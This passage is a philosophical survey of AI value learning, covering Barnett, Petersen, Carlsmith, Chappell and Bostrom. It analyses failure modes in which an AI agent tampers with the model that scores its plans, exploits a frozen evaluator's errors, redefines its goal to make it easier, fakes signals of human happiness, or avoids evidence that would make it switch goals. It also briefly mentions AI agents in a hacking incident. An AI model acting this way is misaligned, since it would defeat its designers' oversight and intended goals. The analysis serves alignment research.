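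In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) makes a more careful case, against Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that the problem has become easier. Barnett agrees that they never thought an advanced AI would fail to understand human values. But he says they also expected it to be hard to write down a function that could tell good outcomes from bad ones, apart from the problem of getting an AI to care about it.

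One of Barnett's examples is a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares describes how Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room because its objective leaves out everything else Mickey cares about. Barnett argues that OpenAI's GPT-4 could already judge such outcomes nearly as well as an ordinary person, and could do so openly when asked. That matters because an AI that merely understands our values might lie about them or say nothing. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

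The usual reply is that the main difficulty was always getting the AI to care. Barnett quotes Soares as saying that "the hard bit is in making it care." He also quotes an admission from MIRI's side that Yudkowsky and others had not expected such good language abilities so early. Barnett seems right that this should have changed some minds. A designer who wants to know whether a plan to fill a cauldron is good can now ask a model instead of having to write a definition of "good".

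It is less clear how the designer can safely use the answer. GPT-4 judged descriptions in human language, so someone has to produce a description that mentions everything important, including the genocide nobody photographed. Demski warns that a powerful search for options that look good to people will find ones that look good but aren't. The same could happen with a model that judges as well as an average person. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgment, and he has a point about ordinary requests, but an ordinary person's judgment has never had to withstand a superintelligence searching for its mistakes.

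A model can also know what people want without acting on it. The OpenAI agents that METR investigated could presumably have explained that nobody wanted them to take part in a hacking incident.

Suppose designers let a language model interpret the letter, and tell a more powerful agent to do whatever the model rates most highly. The agent's goal now refers to the model's ratings instead of the letter, and the agent may find it easier to alter the model than to improve the world. The designers could instead make the goal refer to a particular copy of the model on a particular date. That would remove the reason to tamper with the model, but the agent would still gain by finding plans that this copy wrongly rates as excellent.

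## Philosophers on learned goals and on an envelope that may not exist

Designers who date the letter, or who freeze a copy of the model that interprets it, keep the agent from changing what its goal refers to. But if the goal never changes, it is unclear in what sense the agent learns its values. Petersen gives a general reason to doubt that anything can learn a final goal. He calls it Hume's dilemma, after David Hume's view that beliefs cannot change our goals unless we already have some other goal.

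### Hume's dilemma

Suppose a machine with the final goal of making paperclips switches to making staples. If it switched for a reason, it must have judged by some standard that staples were better, and meeting that standard had been its real final goal. If it had no reason, the change was arbitrary and the machine learned nothing.

Instrumental goals raise no such difficulty. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Within hours it learned to value its queen more than its knights, because keeping the queen usually helped it win, though it would still sacrifice the queen to win a game. Winning was the standard for everything it learned, so it could not have learned to value winning in the same way.

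The envelope agent doesn't escape the dilemma. Its final goal is always to realize what the letter describes, and all it learns is what that is, so it has no standard by which to judge the letter. If it opened the envelope and read "cover all lakes with plastic shopping bags", it would be surprised, because it had thought this unlikely, but it would not object and would start covering the lakes.

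Petersen is still willing to call this learning, and compares it to the change in Ebenezer Scrooge, who stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. We could say Scrooge learned a new final goal, or that he always wanted to be happy and found out how. Petersen thinks Scrooge and the envelope agent both start with a vague and opaque goal and try to make it more precise.

But the letter is only opaque. Its text is fixed before the agent reads it, so the agent can only discover it. The goal "be happy" has no such fixed content, so Scrooge had to decide for himself, at least in part, what a happy life would be. Petersen's own proposal is about goals like Scrooge's.

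### Reasoning toward coherence

Petersen starts from specificationism, the view that we can reason about final ends by filling in the details of ends that are too abstract. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves a lot to fill in, such as whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometers long that could never hold paper.

The machine needs some way to choose among the possible versions of its goal. Petersen suggests that it choose the one that fits best with everything else it believes and wants, while keeping all of those beliefs and wants open to revision. He compares this to planning the tables at a wedding. The planner scores how well each pair of guests gets on, then moves people around to raise the total, without fixing anyone's seat in advance.

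One objection is that coherence is then the machine's real final goal. In the earlier paper, Petersen says that coherence is too formal a standard to count as a goal, but in the later one he allows that we could call it the agent's "true, final, fixed, unlearnable goal". That concession seems right, but it means that he has accommodated Hume's dilemma without refuting it. It also leaves open which goals the machine will end up with, since many different sets of goals are coherent.

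A further danger arises when both beliefs and goals can change. In wishful thinking, we adjust our beliefs to fit what we want. Petersen calls the reverse "thinkful wishing", adjusting what we want to fit what we believe we can have. Someone who can't reach the grapes decides that they were probably sour. A machine told to end hunger might similarly interpret "hunger" as only severe famine, which is easier to end.

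Petersen thinks Bostrom's value learner is under the same pressure, because its plans score better if its utility function favors outcomes that are easy to reach. A letter with a fixed date removes most of this pressure, as well as the reason to overwrite the letter. Petersen's coherence reasoner is more exposed to the pressure, because it has no letter that could make its beliefs about its goal wrong. He accepts that sometimes the belief should change and sometimes the desire, and says the choice depends on whatever else in the system can decide between them.

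### The coherent Caligula

Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant think that any fully coherent agent would be ethical. Petersen acknowledges an objection from Allan Gibbard, who argues that someone like the emperor Caligula could coherently aim to maximize suffering. Petersen therefore relies on both coherence and some beliefs about personal identity that he expects any superintelligence to have.

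Petersen begins with Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street adapted from an example of Derek Parfit's. Hortense never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent needs goals that its later selves will share.

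Software can copy itself, so a machine will see no deep difference between a later self and a separate descendant with the same goals. Petersen argues that because the machine expects its successors to carry on its goals, it should carry on the goals of its predecessors, including its human designers. The designers wanted paperclips that people could use, which requires that people exist. Their goals are also connected to those of other people, so the machine must look for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this search plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

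A machine with Caligula's goal could accept nearly all of this. It could agree that there is no deep distinction between itself and its copies, and conclude that all of them should cause suffering. It could also work out exactly what its designers wanted and use this to torment them. Petersen's argument works only if the machine treats its designers' goals as a guide to its own, but it can be coherent without doing so, just as a child can fully understand why her parents wanted her to be a lawyer and still not want to be one.

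The argument works better for a machine whose goal is vague, since the designers' intentions are an obvious way to settle what counts as a paperclip. But the machine could consult those intentions about paperclips without giving any weight to what the designers want for themselves. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, and says that his argument doesn't cover a machine with a goal simple enough to program exactly.

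### Blending a value out of simpler ones

If coherence can't supply good values, designers have to put something good in at the start. Petersen later proposed giving a machine many simple goals that together point to one complex goal. He calls such agents "miktotelic", from the Greek for "blended" and "goal".

Petersen uses the example of a frog to explain why several goals might work better than one. The frog snaps at small dark things flying past, and we can't tell whether it is after flies or just dark spots. If it snaps only when the thing is also warm and smells right, flies become the better explanation. Similarly, a machine rewarded for smiles might cover the universe with tiny smiley faces, an example he takes from Yudkowsky. Suppose the machine also needs to detect laughter, dancing, certain brain scans, people saying they are happy, and an absence of coercion. It may then have to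 form the idea that one thing, happiness, lies behind most of these signals, and investigate that.

The machine still has to trade the simple goals off against each other. Petersen illustrates this with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the options on ten objectives. Petersen imagines just three, and the totals below follow from his scores.

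| Option | Research | Comfort | Culture | Simple total | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

The result depends on the weights, and the scores don't determine which weights to use. Petersen thinks we worry over such choices because some weightings really are better for us than others, and concludes that there must be a more complex value we are trying to get right. The Raiffas apparently didn't fully trust the arithmetic either. After finishing it, they acted for a week as if they had decided, to see how they slept.

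A machine's designers face a much harder version of this, which Petersen calls the recipe problem. They must find the right simple goals and the right way to combine them. Cooks can work out a recipe by trial and error, but the designers of a superintelligence may get no chance to correct their first error. Happiness also may not be the easiest way to produce all the signals. A superintelligence might be able to fake every one of them, and it would then choose real happiness only if it already cared about the difference.

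### The letter inside Mount Everest

Petersen asks how an agent could come to have the right goal. In *The despair of normative realism bot*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) uses a version of the envelope to ask what happens to an agent whose goal depends on something that may not exist. He credits the idea to Bostrom's example.

Carlsmith's robot assumes that an envelope lies in a platinum chest deep inside Mount Everest. The letter in the envelope gives a method for ranking every world the robot could bring about, and the robot's goal is to make the world rank as high as possible. The robot also has something like intuitions and desires, which it treats as evidence about the letter.

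Then the robot learns that its intuitions and the letter have unrelated origins. Bostrom's agent can study the people who write letters, but this robot has no evidence except its intuitions. It may feel strongly that the letter's goal is happiness, but it would have felt the same if the goal were misery. If it gives both possibilities equal weight, they cancel out. It still has a reason to look for the letter, but it no longer has Bostrom's reason for treating people well in the meantime, which was that the letter's goal is probably something people want.

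Next, the robot finds growing evidence that there is no envelope. It isn't designed to fall back on its desires, so it can only ask what the letter would recommend if there were no letter. Carlsmith thinks this might produce something like an error message. Alternatively, the robot might ignore the worlds without an envelope, because no action ranks above any other in them.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the envelope exists. If it exists, digging for it is worth 80 and helping an injured animal is worth 20, and if it doesn't, both are worth 0. Digging then has an expected utility of 0.8 and helping has 0.2, so the robot digs. If the chance falls to one in a million, both numbers shrink by the same factor and digging is still four times as good, so the robot makes the same choice at any probability above zero.

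The robot can fully accept that the envelope is almost certainly missing and still, without deceiving itself, look for money to search for platinum chests in hidden dimensions. Carlsmith thinks its devotion makes total sense given its goal, and he isn't making fun of it.

### The trapped deer

Carlsmith built the robot as a model of some moral philosophers. Non-naturalist moral realists believe there are facts about what is good or right beyond the facts about the natural world. Many also think that without these extra facts, none of our moral judgments could be true. Carlsmith has met philosophers who think it quite likely that nothing matters in this sense. They treat themselves as envelope robots by ignoring that possibility when they decide what to do, because if it were true, no choice would be better than another.

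He doubts that everyone is like this, and thinks that he is not. He imagines learning for certain that the natural world is all there is, and then finding a deer with its leg caught in barbed wire. It is in pain and wants to get free, and he and his friend want to free it. They do, and go home to bandage their hands. He doesn't expect to feel at a loss, or to start hoping that there are non-natural facts.

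One commenter on the post admitted to being "such an envelope worshiper" and found life hollow without some transcendent source of meaning. But the commenter was already certain that no such source existed, and said that learning this would change nothing in practice. The commenter would therefore act as Carlsmith expects to, but feel differently. Carlsmith concedes that such reactions are fallible evidence of what we assume when we make moral judgments.

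Realists have a good answer to part of this. In *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?*, Richard Yetter Chappell argues that a good person cares about natural facts, such as the deer's pain, rather than non-natural ones. The pain is the reason to free the deer, and the non-natural property of badness only "marks" the pain as giving us that reason. Someone who cared about goodness in the abstract, and about the deer only because helping it was good, would have a kind of moral fetish. On this view, the robot is a poor model of a realist, because it cares about the ranking, and about highly ranked things only because of their rank.

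Chappell allows some exceptions. A person could know everything about the psychology of chickens and still be unsure whether it is wrong to kill happy ones painlessly. That person could reasonably want to know which facts about chickens matter, and this is more like wanting to read the letter.

*Ambiguously Normative Testimony* (2019), a post on Chappell's blog, describes a hypothetical reliable oracle who reports that most of the things we think bad share a non-natural property, but some don't. If torturing animals were among the exceptions, Chappell would sooner give up non-naturalism than believe that torturing them is okay. On a moral question he was less sure about, he might change his view to fit the report.

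So Chappell, too, would free the deer. He and Carlsmith disagree about whether our moral judgments need non-natural facts to make them true, and the deer example doesn't settle that. But if Chappell would drop the theory before the judgment, he is more confident in the judgment than in the theory meant to explain it, which is close to what Carlsmith wanted to show.

The realist also has to explain how we could know what is written in the letter. Carlsmith sees a parallel between the robot's useless intuitions and this kind of realism, since non-natural facts seem to play no part in causing our moral beliefs. In *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021), Chappell replies to another of Carlsmith's questions, whether it could turn out that we should maximize helium. He says that the basic moral truths could not have been different, and that if we can know them at all, we know them without observation.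 This makes them unlike the contents of a letter, which could have been anything.

The fact that moral truths are necessary doesn't show that moral reasoning gives us evidence about them. Whether a particular thousand-digit number is prime could not have been different either, but a coin toss gives us no evidence about it. A calculation does, because its result depends on the number. The realist needs moral reasoning to resemble the calculation rather than the coin toss.

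### A goal to fall back on

Some people can apparently go on caring about deer even after their theory of value fails. An AI will do something similar only if its designers arrange it. Bostrom considers such a fallback in chapter 13, where he discusses telling an AI to do whatever is morally right. If there are no suitable moral truths, he suggests, the AI could switch to humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for roughly what we would want if we knew more and had thought longer. Alternatively, it could shut itself down.

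With a fallback, Carlsmith's robot would help the animal instead of digging. Suppose that if the envelope doesn't exist, helping the animal is worth 10 and digging is still worth 0. With a 1 percent chance that the envelope exists, helping now has an expected utility of 10.1 (0.2 plus 9.9), against 0.8 for digging.

Bostrom would have the AI switch when it is sufficiently confident that there are no moral truths. If the threshold were 95 percent, a robot that was 94 percent sure there was no envelope would still spend everything on digging. It would also have a reason to avoid any evidence that might push it over the threshold, because switching would be a loss by its present goal.

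Designers could avoid this by including the fallback in the goal from the start, so that the robot aims to follow the letter if there is one and otherwise to help animals. The robot would then give each part its due weight and have no reason to avoid evidence. But the designers would still have to scale the letter's scores against the fallback's, as with any two goals. If the letter's scores counted 1,000 times as much, the robot would go back to the mountain.
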